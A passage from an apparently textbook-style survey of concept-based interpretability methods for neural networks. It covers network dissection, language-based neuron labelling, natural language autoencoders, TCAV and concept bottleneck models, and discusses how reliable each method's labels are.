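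Zhou and colleagues also followed individual units while they retrained AlexNet to recognise scenes instead of objects. Of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, 139 kept their labels. Among the 117 that changed, the old and new concepts had similar shapes for 47 units, similar textures for 31 and similar colours for 18. One unit's label changed from white dogs to waterfalls. These categories have little in common, but the pictures look alike, so the name of an object may hide the visual pattern that a unit responds to.

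### What accuracy leaves out

Versions of AlexNet with and without batch normalisation had almost the same accuracy, but one had far fewer units that matched a concept. This is why researchers might measure a network's units as well as its accuracy. The contrast was even clearer in an experiment that mixed a layer's units, which reduced the number of unique detectors by 80% without changing what the network could compute.

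However, when Bau and colleagues trained a simple classifier of human actions on the last-layer activations of many networks, networks with more unique object detectors tended to give better results. The training method could explain much of this correlation, because networks trained on labels formed one cluster and those trained without labels formed another. The best network for recognising actions was a ResNet trained on ImageNet, although the ResNet trained on Places had more unique object detectors.

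Labels on units can also help to explain a single decision. Zhou and colleagues did this with a linear classifier, whose score for a class is

s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_Nx_N,

where x_n is the activation of unit n added up over the image and w_n is its weight. Unit n contributes exactly w_nx_n to the score, so sorting these products shows which units mattered most. The classifier labelled one photograph of gardening as "cutting vegetables", and an important unit in that decision was one for tables, which had responded to the ground. An attribution map could have highlighted the ground, but it would not have suggested that the network treated the ground as a table. The explanation is only as good as the unit's label, and it says nothing about how the earlier layers produced the activation. Whether a network relies on its labelled units in general is a question for experiments that switch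 them off, which Bau and colleagues carried out in 2020.

### Concepts missing from the list

Network dissection cannot find a concept that is not on its list. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to the corner of a room, which Broden doesn't mark. They add that a unit may be too specific for the list. Suppose chairs cover 10,000 pixels and a unit is active on exactly the 300 of those pixels that show the legs of wooden stools. Its IoU with "chair" is 300/10,000, or 0.03, so it fails the cut-off although it is perfectly selective. The method also tests units one at a time, so it will miss a concept that several units represent together.

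When the list lacks the right concept for a unit, the method may still give the unit another label that matches well enough. Bau and colleagues show a unit that people described as "horizontal lines" and the method labelled "crosswalk". It labelled another unit "chequered" that people had described as "windows". Later researchers have used much longer lists. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), for example, labels units in vision transformers by choosing from 20,000 common English words. It still uses Broden's 63,305 images, along with 50,000 from ImageNet.

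A unit's label depends on the choice of images as well as the choice of words. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 units of a scene classifier twice, using two of the collections that make up Broden. The two labels were very different for 60 units. One unit was labelled a pool table detector with the first collection and a horse detector with the second. A concept from one collection usually scored below 0.04 in the other, which is evidence against the units responding to both concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images similar to the network's training images. Small changes to the same images can also change the labels. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023), adding slight random noise changed over 17% of the labels in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier, and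 higher layers were more susceptible than lower ones.

### A score or a picture

Feature visualisation needs neither labelled images nor a list of concepts, so a constructed image can show horizontal lines or the corner of a room even if nobody has labelled them in a dataset. But someone has to interpret the image, and two people may describe it differently. Zhou, Bau and Torralba object that visualisations don't establish which concept a unit detects or how accurately. With network dissection, researchers can answer both questions using a score that they can compare across thousands of units, provided that the concept is on the list.

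Network dissection also measures responses to real photographs, so it avoids the unusual activations that constructed images may cause. However, it cannot distinguish a unit that detects airplanes from one that detects the shiny barred tubes in Räz's example.

Researchers can use the methods together. If a constructed image suggests that a unit responds to the corners of rooms, they can mark corners in a set of photographs and calculate the unit's IoU with the new concept.

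## When is a unit's label correct?

Adding room corners to the list of concepts would correct one unit's label, but only after someone suspected that corners were missing. Since 2020, researchers have instead widened the range of possible labels, first to logical formulas and then to ordinary language. A richer vocabulary lets a label fit a unit more closely, but it also makes it less clear what a correct label is, because many descriptions can fit the same activations.

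### Formulas instead of single words

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the concepts and the IoU score of network dissection but let labels combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. One unit matched "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used a beam search. It scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It then combines each of these with every other concept, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats this step until the formulas reach a set length.

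For the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. The best single concept for unit 106 was "bullring", but it was much too narrow and had an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula, which included baseball fields, tennis courts and several other sports fields but excluded football fields, reached 0.17. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

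The search can miss the best formula if that formula starts from a concept outside the top ten. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) estimates that a complete search in the same setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, too many to run.

### Written descriptions

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes a phrase for each unit. Its training data came from people who looked at the image regions that most activated a unit and described what they had in common. Three people did this for each of 20,000 units from seven vision models. From their descriptions, one model learned to estimate p(d | E), the probability that a person would give the description d for a unit's 15 top images E. Another learned p(d), the probability of that description for any unit. MILAN generates 50 candidates and chooses the one with the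 highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2.

The second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose people would describe a unit's images as "similar objects" 10% of the time and as "splashes of water" 5% of the time. If they use the first phrase for 10% of all units and the second for 0.1%, the scores are −1.84 and −1.61, so MILAN chooses "splashes of water".

On four networks left out of its training, MILAN produced descriptions that agreed with people's more closely than the labels from network dissection or logical formulas did. It made mistakes with unfamiliar things, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes. Agreement with people is a limited test because those people saw only regions that activated the unit, as did the raters who checked network dissection. One unit responded to grass near animals but not to grass alone, and people could easily have called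 it a grass unit.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units without human descriptions, using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP scores how similar each word in a list is to each picture in a collection. The method then compares each word's scores with the unit's activations on the same pictures and labels the unit with the best-matching word. Because nobody has to annotate the pictures, the list can contain thousands of words, but any mistakes CLIP makes about the pictures carry over to the labels.

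In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label units in GPT-2, an older language model. They gave GPT-4 passages of text with a unit's activation on each word or word fragment, and it wrote a short explanation. They then gave it the explanation without the activations, and it predicted them. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 units this way, though OpenAI's announcement acknowledged that its explanations were worse than people's.

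### Three standards for a label

One way to judge a label is to treat the unit as a detector of the labelled concept. Precision is then the share of activating inputs that are instances of the concept, and recall is the share of instances that activate the unit. A stricter standard requires the label to predict how strongly each input activates the unit, and correlation measures how well it does so.

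A label can meet one of these standards and fail another. Take the unit for pets in the example from Oikarinen and colleagues, and suppose that its activation is 9 for each of two dogs, 3 for a cat, and 0 for a bear, a monkey, a flamingo, a car and a lamp. If any activation above 2 counts as active, three possible labels have the following scores:

| Label | Precision | Recall | Correlation with activation |
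|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

"Animal" has perfect precision, because everything that activates the unit is an animal, but half of the animals don't activate it. "Dog" has perfect recall but doesn't cover the cat, which also activates the unit. "Pet" has perfect precision and recall, yet "dog" predicts the strength of the activations better. If the cut-off were 5 instead of 2, "dog" would have perfect precision and recall.

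The right standard depends on what the label is for. Inferring from a high activation that a picture shows a pet requires high precision, while using the unit to find every picture of a pet requires high recall. Neither precision nor recall measures whether the unit affects the network's output. Researchers have to test that by intervening on the unit.

Many disagreements about labels come from measuring different things. The raters who checked network dissection, for example, tested only precision. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) compared single concepts with three-concept formulas in four networks. The formula had a higher IoU, which is also what the search maximises, for nearly every unit. The paper also measured the share of images containing the labelled thing in which the unit's active region overlapped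 it. By this measure, the formula was better for only 43% to 61% of units. However, this measure is no more neutral than IoU. It is a kind of recall and ignores whatever else activates the unit, so it favours narrow labels.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether units labelled by GPT-4 were active on all the texts that fitted their labels, and only on those. Even the labels GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates.

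### Sanity checks for the measures

Oikarinen and colleagues showed that nearly all existing ways of scoring a label fit a single framework. Let a be the list of a unit's activations on a set of inputs, and let c be a list recording whether the concept is present in each input. A score is a function s(a, c). Evaluations differ in the function, the inputs, whether people or a model supply c, and whether each entry represents a picture, a pixel or a word.

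Next, they tested 18 such functions with two checks modelled on the randomisation tests for attribution maps. The missing labels test takes a correct label and deletes about half of its instances at random, which makes it too narrow. The extra labels test adds random instances until there are about twice as many, which makes it too broad. The score should fall in both cases. To pass, it had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units. The researchers applied the checks to real units from vision and language models and to simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. The table shows the results for real units:

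| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |

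Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names "precision" and "recall" because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity. The table uses the definitions above.

Most failures occur because concepts are rare. Suppose a concept appears in 10 of 10,000 pictures and a unit detects it perfectly. A label that misses five of the ten still has an accuracy of 99.95%, but its IoU is only 0.5. IoU is related to precision P and recall R by 1/IoU = 1/P + 1/R − 1, so it is high only if both are high. The F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), has the same property and ranks labels in the same order as IoU.

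Correlation passed when the inputs were a fair sample but failed when half of them were drawn from those that activated the unit most, which is how Bills and colleagues had sampled. With that sampling, correlation fell for only 60.3% of units in the extra labels test. The sample then has so few ordinary inputs that it may include none that show a label is much too broad. This helps explain how GPT-4's labels could have high correlations and still make many errors.

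The researchers also tested the measures on units whose function they already knew, such as the output units for particular classes. Correlation was best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones, ahead of cosine similarity, the area under the precision–recall curve and IoU. They suggest it beats IoU because IoU's cut-off discards information about how strongly a unit activates. They recommend the five measures that passed, but warn that cosine similarity is sensitive to a unit's average activation. Passing is only a minimum requirement, and does not show whether the list c is accurate or the inputs are varied enough.

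### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, abandoned the unit as the thing to describe. Their method writes a description of a language model's whole activation vector in one layer, at one position in one text. The verbaliser, a modified copy of the language model, takes the vector h in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs z. The reconstructor, a shortened copy of the same model, receives only those paragraphs and outputs a vector AR(z). Training adjusts both copies to minimise the average of

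‖h − AR(z)‖².

This formula does not require z to be readable or true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on another model's summaries of the preceding text, then penalised the verbaliser for departing from the style of those summaries. The finished systems reconstructed 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

Because each description covers a single vector, it has no precision or recall over a set of inputs. Its quality is measured by reconstruction instead, which does not guarantee accuracy. The descriptions often contained false claims about the text the model was processing, and these stayed about as frequent throughout training even as reconstruction improved. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at neighbouring positions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the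 company's own account of the method, advises reading the descriptions for themes and seeking independent confirmation. In one case, the descriptions suggested that an early version of the model Claude was treating an English-speaking user as a Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activation. In their example, a description states that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. If so, replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class,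 might leave the reconstruction score almost unchanged. They compare this to Kripke's point that a description can fix what a word refers to without giving its meaning, as "the length of a stick in Paris" once did for "metre".

Two experiments support their argument. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. The activation's own description beat descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat versions of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, over 35 comparisons, which are too few to distinguish this from guessing. The test also assumed the original description was true. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time and found that only about 2% had a detectable effect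 on the reconstruction. The test isn't very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. But the reconstruction remained accurate after paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests the score mostly reflects the general subject.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones during a short final phase of training, and the descriptions became substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that longer training kept improving reconstruction but made the descriptions less useful for some purposes, such as working out when a book was written.

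### The best of a bad lot

Räz questions the step from "this label fits best" to "this is what the unit detects". He adapts an objection that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised against inferring that the best available explanation of some evidence is true. Applied to network dissection, it runs as follows:

1. The method compares a unit's activations with a limited list of concepts.
2. It chooses the concept on the list that fits best.
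3. Some concept will fit best even if the right one is not on the list.
4. Therefore, being the best fit does not show that a label is correct.

Mu and Andreas found that the best three-concept formula for one unit was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". After looking at the pictures, they concluded that the unit detected vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. Logical formulas had enormously extended the list of possible labels without adding the right concept.

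A limited list of labels is less of a problem for methods that report how well the best label fits, because a low score can be a sign that the list is inadequate. A low score is less informative in network dissection, where even a good label can have a low IoU. Open-ended language is more likely to provide the right description, but it doesn't remove the problem. MILAN still chooses from 50 candidates, and it has learned only the kinds of description in its training data. A longer list also contains more labels that may fit well by coincidence.

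Räz suspects that feature visualisation has a similar weakness, because the search may not find the best image. He accepts that people can overcome the limits of a list by inspecting the active regions themselves, but this leads to his other objection.

### Several meanings for the same pictures

The second argument, based on Quine's indeterminacy of reference, lies behind the example of the barred tube that people take for an airplane:

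1. The methods specify or recognise a concept through a limited set of examples.
2. The same examples, and the same regions within them, fit several concepts with different meanings.
3. If a unit's activations match one of these concepts on the examples, they match the others equally well.
4. Therefore, the match does not establish which concept the network uses.

Unlike the bad-lot argument, this one applies even if "airplane" is on the list and has a perfect score. It also applies to feature visualisation, since someone still has to decide what the constructed image shows.

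How much the argument matters depends on the alternative meaning. The right pictures can distinguish "airplane" from "barred tube", but "airplane" and "visible surface of an airplane" apply to exactly the same regions in every picture, so no pattern of activations could favour one label over the other. The choice between these two labels makes no difference to predicting when the unit will be active, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether the network represents anything about airplanes beyond their appearance.

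### How far the remedies go

Räz proposes combining methods that have different weaknesses. For example, feature visualisation relies on an optimisation search that isn't needed to find a concept activation vector, which is a direction that a simple classifier learns from examples of a concept. If both methods indicate the same concept, the result is less likely to be an artefact of either one. Räz acknowledges that agreement never fully confirms a label and is only as reliable as the methods themselves.

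Agreement between methods is weak evidence that a label is correct when the methods share a source of error. Network dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect all start from a unit's responses to photographs, so they could all mislabel a detector of barred tubes as a detector of airplanes. A constructed image of a tube without wings would be more informative, though people might still take it for part of an airplane.

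Räz also proposes using synthetic datasets that label intermediate concepts, such as body parts and textures, as well as the final classes. Researchers could then create pictures of airplanes without bars and of barred tubes that are not airplanes, and see which activate the unit. Räz regards finding a principled way to label the intermediate concepts as one of the main challenges. Researchers also have to think of an alternative label before they can create pictures to test it, and a network may respond differently to synthetic pictures than to photographs.

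Dingeto's work on natural language autoencoders shows both the value and the limits of synthetic data. Dingeto generated texts from templates and so knew the correct description of each activation exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. This would have been hard to establish without exact knowledge of the texts. But Denamganaï looked for private codes in an autoencoder trained on a real language model and found none. Rewording a description while keeping its meaning shifted the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the distance to the description of another activation.

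## Concepts as directions: testing a network for a concept the user chooses

Labelling methods start with a unit or an activation and look for a description of it, but people often already have a concept they want to test. A doctor may want to know whether the rulers in some photographs influence a skin-cancer classifier, and labelling hundreds of units would be an indirect way to find out. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which measures whether the score for a class is sensitive to a concept that the user supplies through examples.

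### From examples to a score

The procedure for testing whether stripes matter to the class "zebra" is as follows:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run the network on both sets and record one layer's activations for each picture as a vector a.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of vectors. Its boundary is the flat surface w·a + b = 0, and w is perpendicular (normal) to it, pointing towards the striped side. Scaled to length 1, w is the concept activation vector v.
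4. For each zebra photograph x, calculate how fast the zebra score h changes as the activations move along v:

   S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h(a(x) + εv) − h(a(x))] / ε = ∇h(a(x)) · v.

5. Report the share of the zebra photographs X for which this sensitivity is positive:

   TCAV score = |{x ∈ X : S(x) > 0}| / |X|.

Suppose the layer has two units and the classifier's boundary is 4a_1 + 3a_2 = 15. The vector (4, 3) is perpendicular to this line, and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the rest of the network computes the zebra score as h = 2a_1 − 3 max(0, a_1 + a_2 − 4). When a_1 + a_2 is below 4, the gradient is (2, 0) and the sensitivity is 1.6. Above 4, the gradient is (−1, −3) and the sensitivity is −2.6. Four zebra photographs with activations (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 2) give three positive sensitivities and one negative one, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

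The score uses only the sign of the concept's effect on each photograph, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photograph scores 1. If only linear steps follow a layer, the gradient is the same for every photograph and the score can only be 0 or 1. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) leaves out such layers for this reason.

Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train many vectors, typically 500, each with a new set of random pictures, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues instead compare the concept's scores with those of vectors trained to separate one random set from another, so they don't have to assume that meaningless vectors average 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed Kim and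 colleagues' test.

Network dissection finds the concept that best fits a given unit, while TCAV tests whether a class score rises along the direction of a given concept, which can combine every unit in the layer. TCAV also takes the network's output into account, which IoU does not. But TCAV relies on a derivative, which describes only the effect of a very small change to the activations. To find out whether the network needs the concept, researchers have to erase it and see what the network can no longer do.

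### Captions, dumbbells and eye disease

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks for which they could estimate the right answer. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions in which the captions were more or less reliable. A network that still recognised cabs without captions must have learned to use the picture, so they used performance without captions to estimate how much the picture mattered. The TCAV scores closely matched this estimate. For cabs, the picture mattered more than the caption in all four networks, while for cucumbers the balance varied. When 50 people tried to identify the more important concept from attribution maps, they were right only 52% of the time, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. The test suits TCAV well, because Kim and colleagues had already reduced the possible answers to two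 clearly separate concepts.

TCAV also quantified an earlier observation by Mordvintsev and colleagues, who had seen arms in their visualisations of the class "dumbbell". Using only 30 pictures per concept, it ranked "arms" as the most important of the concepts tested for that class. In a model that grades diabetic eye disease, a type of aneurysm typical of more severe disease had a fairly high TCAV score for the mild grade, which may explain why the model often graded mild cases as moderate.

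### Is a concept a single direction?

TCAV assumes that a flat boundary can separate examples of a concept from other pictures. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that there is no reason to expect this, since the network never sees the concept's labels during training. In their example, a classifier of tigers, lions, cows and zebras has a layer with two units, which represents zebras at (0, 0), tigers at (1, 1), lions at (0, 1) and cows at (1, 0). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, so the network can recognise each of them. But no straight line can separate the striped animals (zebras and tigers) from the plain ones (lions and cows), even though the layer clearly distinguishes the two groups.

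*Concept Activation Regions* replaces the vector with a region, using a classifier whose curved boundary can enclose several clusters. The score is the share of a class's pictures whose activations fall inside the region. The paper reports that regions describe the layout of concepts more accurately than vectors do, and that the scores agree better with human annotations. However, the new score no longer measures sensitivity, only how often the concept and the class occur together, as do the necessity and sufficiency measures of Feng and colleagues.

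A vector can also point the wrong way even when a flat boundary separates the examples. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that the classifier's weights depend on any signal that helps to separate the two sets, even one unrelated to the concept. Suppose unit 1 responds to stripes and contrast, while unit 2 responds only to contrast. Stripes add 1 to unit 1, so their true direction is (1, 0). If contrast adds the same random amount to both units, and each unit also has independent noise with the same variance as that amount, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (2, −1). It subtracts unit 2 to cancel part of the contrast. If the gradient of the class score is (1, 3), the sensitivity is 1 along the true direction but 2 − 3 = −1 along the classifier's weights, so the test gives the wrong sign.

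Pahde and colleagues propose using the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, which is (1, 0) in this example. To test it, they added timestamps to skin photographs, brightened X-rays of hands and generated images of synthetic birds, to compare activations for the same picture with and without a concept. In every convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network, this difference was closer to the true direction than the weights of a linear classifier were. The classifier detected the concept better, so which vector to use depends on the purpose.

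### Do the examples determine the concept?

The difference of averages still includes anything else that differs between the two sets of pictures. If most of the striped examples are animals on grass, the vector will partly represent grass. Results therefore depend on who collected the examples and where.

Ramaswamy and colleagues, whose relabelling of units showed how much network dissection depends on its images, also trained two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one on each of the same two collections. The vectors detected their concepts well within their own collection, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For "rock" it was slightly negative. Some of this difference may come from unrelated signals in the classifiers' weights rather than differences in the concepts themselves. Either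 way, a result from one collection may not hold for another.

A concept vector also depends on which pictures are used as examples without the concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained vectors for medical concepts in a skin-cancer classifier. With random pictures as the negative set, the linear classifiers were right only 50–65% of the time. Using pictures that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept raised this to 60–75%, but then "regular vascular structures" was more similar to "irregular vascular structures" than to any other concept. This was probably because the two shared a negative set, so both vectors partly represented the presence of vascular structures. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors gave meaningful scores.

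Concepts that occur together in the network's training data cause a similar problem. In one synthetic dataset, Nicolson and colleagues made triangles the only shapes that could be red. The network had a high TCAV score for "red" in the class "striped triangles", although triangles could also be blue or green. It correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably didn't rely on red. The vector for "red" had become similar to the one for "triangle".

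Collecting more pictures only partly solves this problem. *FastCAV* (2025) recommends at least 60 examples per concept, twice as many as Kim and colleagues used for dumbbells. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that the variance caused by the choice of random pictures is inversely proportional to the number of random pictures for the vector itself. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often stops falling. If a photograph's sensitivity is almost zero, a very small change in the vector can change its sign, and the score counts every sign change equally, however small the change in sensitivity.

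Averaging the scores from s independent runs divides their variance by s. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend splitting, for example, 2,000 random pictures among 20 runs instead of using them all in one. This makes the score more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate, because every run uses the same examples of the concept. The usual significance test also relies on a single set of examples, so it can show that "striped" differs from random pictures, but not that another person's striped pictures would give the same result.

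### Layers that disagree

A user must also choose a layer, and the choice can reverse the result. In a network that Nicolson and colleagues trained on synthetic shapes, the concept "cross" counted in favour of the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next. Linear classifiers detected shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer tested, so a failure to represent crosses doesn't explain the contradiction.

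To measure how often this happens, they calculated

consistency = |2(q − 0.5)|,

where q is the share of layers in which the concept scores above random vectors. If three layers out of four agree, the result is 0.5. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average was 0.87, and complete disagreement was rare, at 2.1% of cases. In 14% of cases, though, at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest.

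Nicolson and colleagues also proved that vectors in two layers can almost never be equivalent. A vector u in the earlier layer is equivalent to a vector v in the later one only if adding u to the earlier activations adds v to the later ones for every input. The function max(0, x) prevents this, because adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the result by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 changes nothing. Tests in two layers therefore measure somewhat different versions of a concept. Nicolson and colleagues advise testing several layers, which reveals any contradiction between the scores but doesn't settle which score to trust.

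### Encoded or used?

The doctor wants to know whether the classifier relies on rulers, but a layer may encode rulers merely because they are in the picture. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested this with skin photographs to which they added the outline of a microscope lens. They first trained a classifier on photographs without the outline, so it could not have learned to use the outline as a sign of cancer. They then audited this classifier on nine datasets, across which the correlation between the outline and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. As the correlation rose, a linear classifier of the activations assigned more importance to the outline, up to 12% of the total for all the concepts tested. Two scores based on concept activation vectors stayed high throughout. These methods had measured a pattern in the audit data rather than something the network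 had learned.

ICON instead considers all the concepts together. It estimates how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the correct class. It also reports the share that none of them explains. In the last two layers of the same network, ICON assigned the outline less than 1%. For networks trained on photographs with the outline, the outline's share of the importance in the output layer rose to 43% as the shortcut became more reliable.

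ICON also assumes that concepts are linear. When two concepts overlap, it assigns the shared variance to the stronger one, so it may understate a weaker concept that the network uses. A concept can also explain variance in a layer without affecting the output. ICON found the outline in the early layers of both kinds of network, which differed only in later layers. The evidence that a network relies on a concept is that the concept persists up to the output.

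Ramaswamy and colleagues raise another doubt about whether networks use the concepts in an explanation. One explanation of the class "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub", but all three were harder to learn from a network's activations than "bathroom". If a network represents bathtubs less reliably than bathrooms, it is unlikely to recognise bathrooms mainly by detecting bathtubs. This evidence is only indirect, because the activations came from a network trained on ImageNet and not from the scene classifier under study.

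### Building the concepts in

A concept bottleneck model is designed to use chosen concepts. It first predicts a list of named concepts from the input, then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the class (*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, 2025). A user can read and correct the predicted concepts. By contrast, TCAV tests an existing network that was not required to learn the concept.

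The design can fail through leakage, in which the predicted concepts carry information that the real concepts do not. Suppose a model classifies birds as gulls or crows using one concept, "has wings", which is true of both. If it predicts 0.9 for gulls and 0.7 for crows, both values correctly round to 1, but the next step can still separate the birds with a cut-off of 0.8. A user who corrects a crow's value to 1, because it has wings, will change the model's output to "gull".

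*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) expresses leakage about the class as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true concept, Ĉ the prediction, Y the class, and I the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If gulls and crows are equally common, the true concept provides 0 bits about the class and the prediction provides 1. Predictions can also carry extra information about each other, and some designs include a bypass that lets information reach the output without going through the concepts at all.

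Leakage is hard to notice because it need not reduce accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and uses it to predict the class "male". One test for leakage is to keep only concepts that are irrelevant to the task and check whether the model can still predict the class.

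Rounding each prediction to 0 or 1, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes, would remove the leak in the bird example. Leakage can still occur with rounded values, though it is weaker. The same paper warns that concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a vector instead of one number to improve accuracy, tend to leak more. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured both kinds of leakage in four designs, with one training run each:

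| Design | Extra information about the class | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The ECBM's low leakage figures are misleading because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts, and can do so without encoding extra information in them. Low leakage therefore doesn't guarantee that the concepts explain the answer.

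### Letting the network supply the concepts

Both TCAV and bottleneck models need someone to think of the right concepts. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) automated this step with a method called ACE. ACE cuts about 50 pictures of a class into segments of three sizes, runs each segment through the network and groups segments with similar activations. It treats each group as examples of one concept and computes a TCAV score for that concept.

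For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. The researchers looked at 50 training pictures and found jerseys in 48. People could pick out a segment that didn't belong to a group 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts labelled by hand. Naming the groups was harder, as only 56% of people on average chose the most common word or a synonym. When the researchers removed a class's five most important concepts, the network misclassified over 80% of the pictures it had previously got right. ACE can find only concepts that occupy a segment, so it would miss the sepia tone, as LIME does.

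A list of important concepts may still leave out much of what the network uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, call a set of concepts complete if its scores are sufficient to recover the model's predictions. Completeness can be written as

(accuracy from the concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance).

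If a model is right 90% of the time, the best prediction from the concept scores is right 74% of the time, and guessing is right 10% of the time, then completeness is (74 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.8. Yeh and colleagues search for a set of concepts that is close to complete. The search also favours concepts that people can interpret, because a single "concept" that encoded the model's final answer would be complete but explain nothing. They then use Shapley values to divide the credit among the concepts.

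Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, find concepts by factorising a layer's activations:

A ≈ UW.

Each row of A holds the activations for one piece of an image, each row of W is the direction of one concept, and U records how much of each concept is in each piece. For example, if the directions are (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the activations (2, 5, 1) are twice the first direction plus the second. No number in U or W is negative, so concepts can only add to one another. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that this approach requires non-negative activations, which max(0, x) guarantees. Sparse autoencoders also break activations down into learned directions, but usually use many more of them.

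CRAFT can divide a concept into sub-concepts and show where each one appears in a picture. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. CRAFT found two concepts behind the mistake, which Fel and colleagues named "dirt" and "ski pants". Dirt is common in pictures of shovels, and people often wear ski pants to clear snow. The factorisation provides the directions and the matching image pieces, but people choose the names. A name like "ski pants" therefore needs the same checks as any other label.

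## Is the single unit the right thing to inspect?

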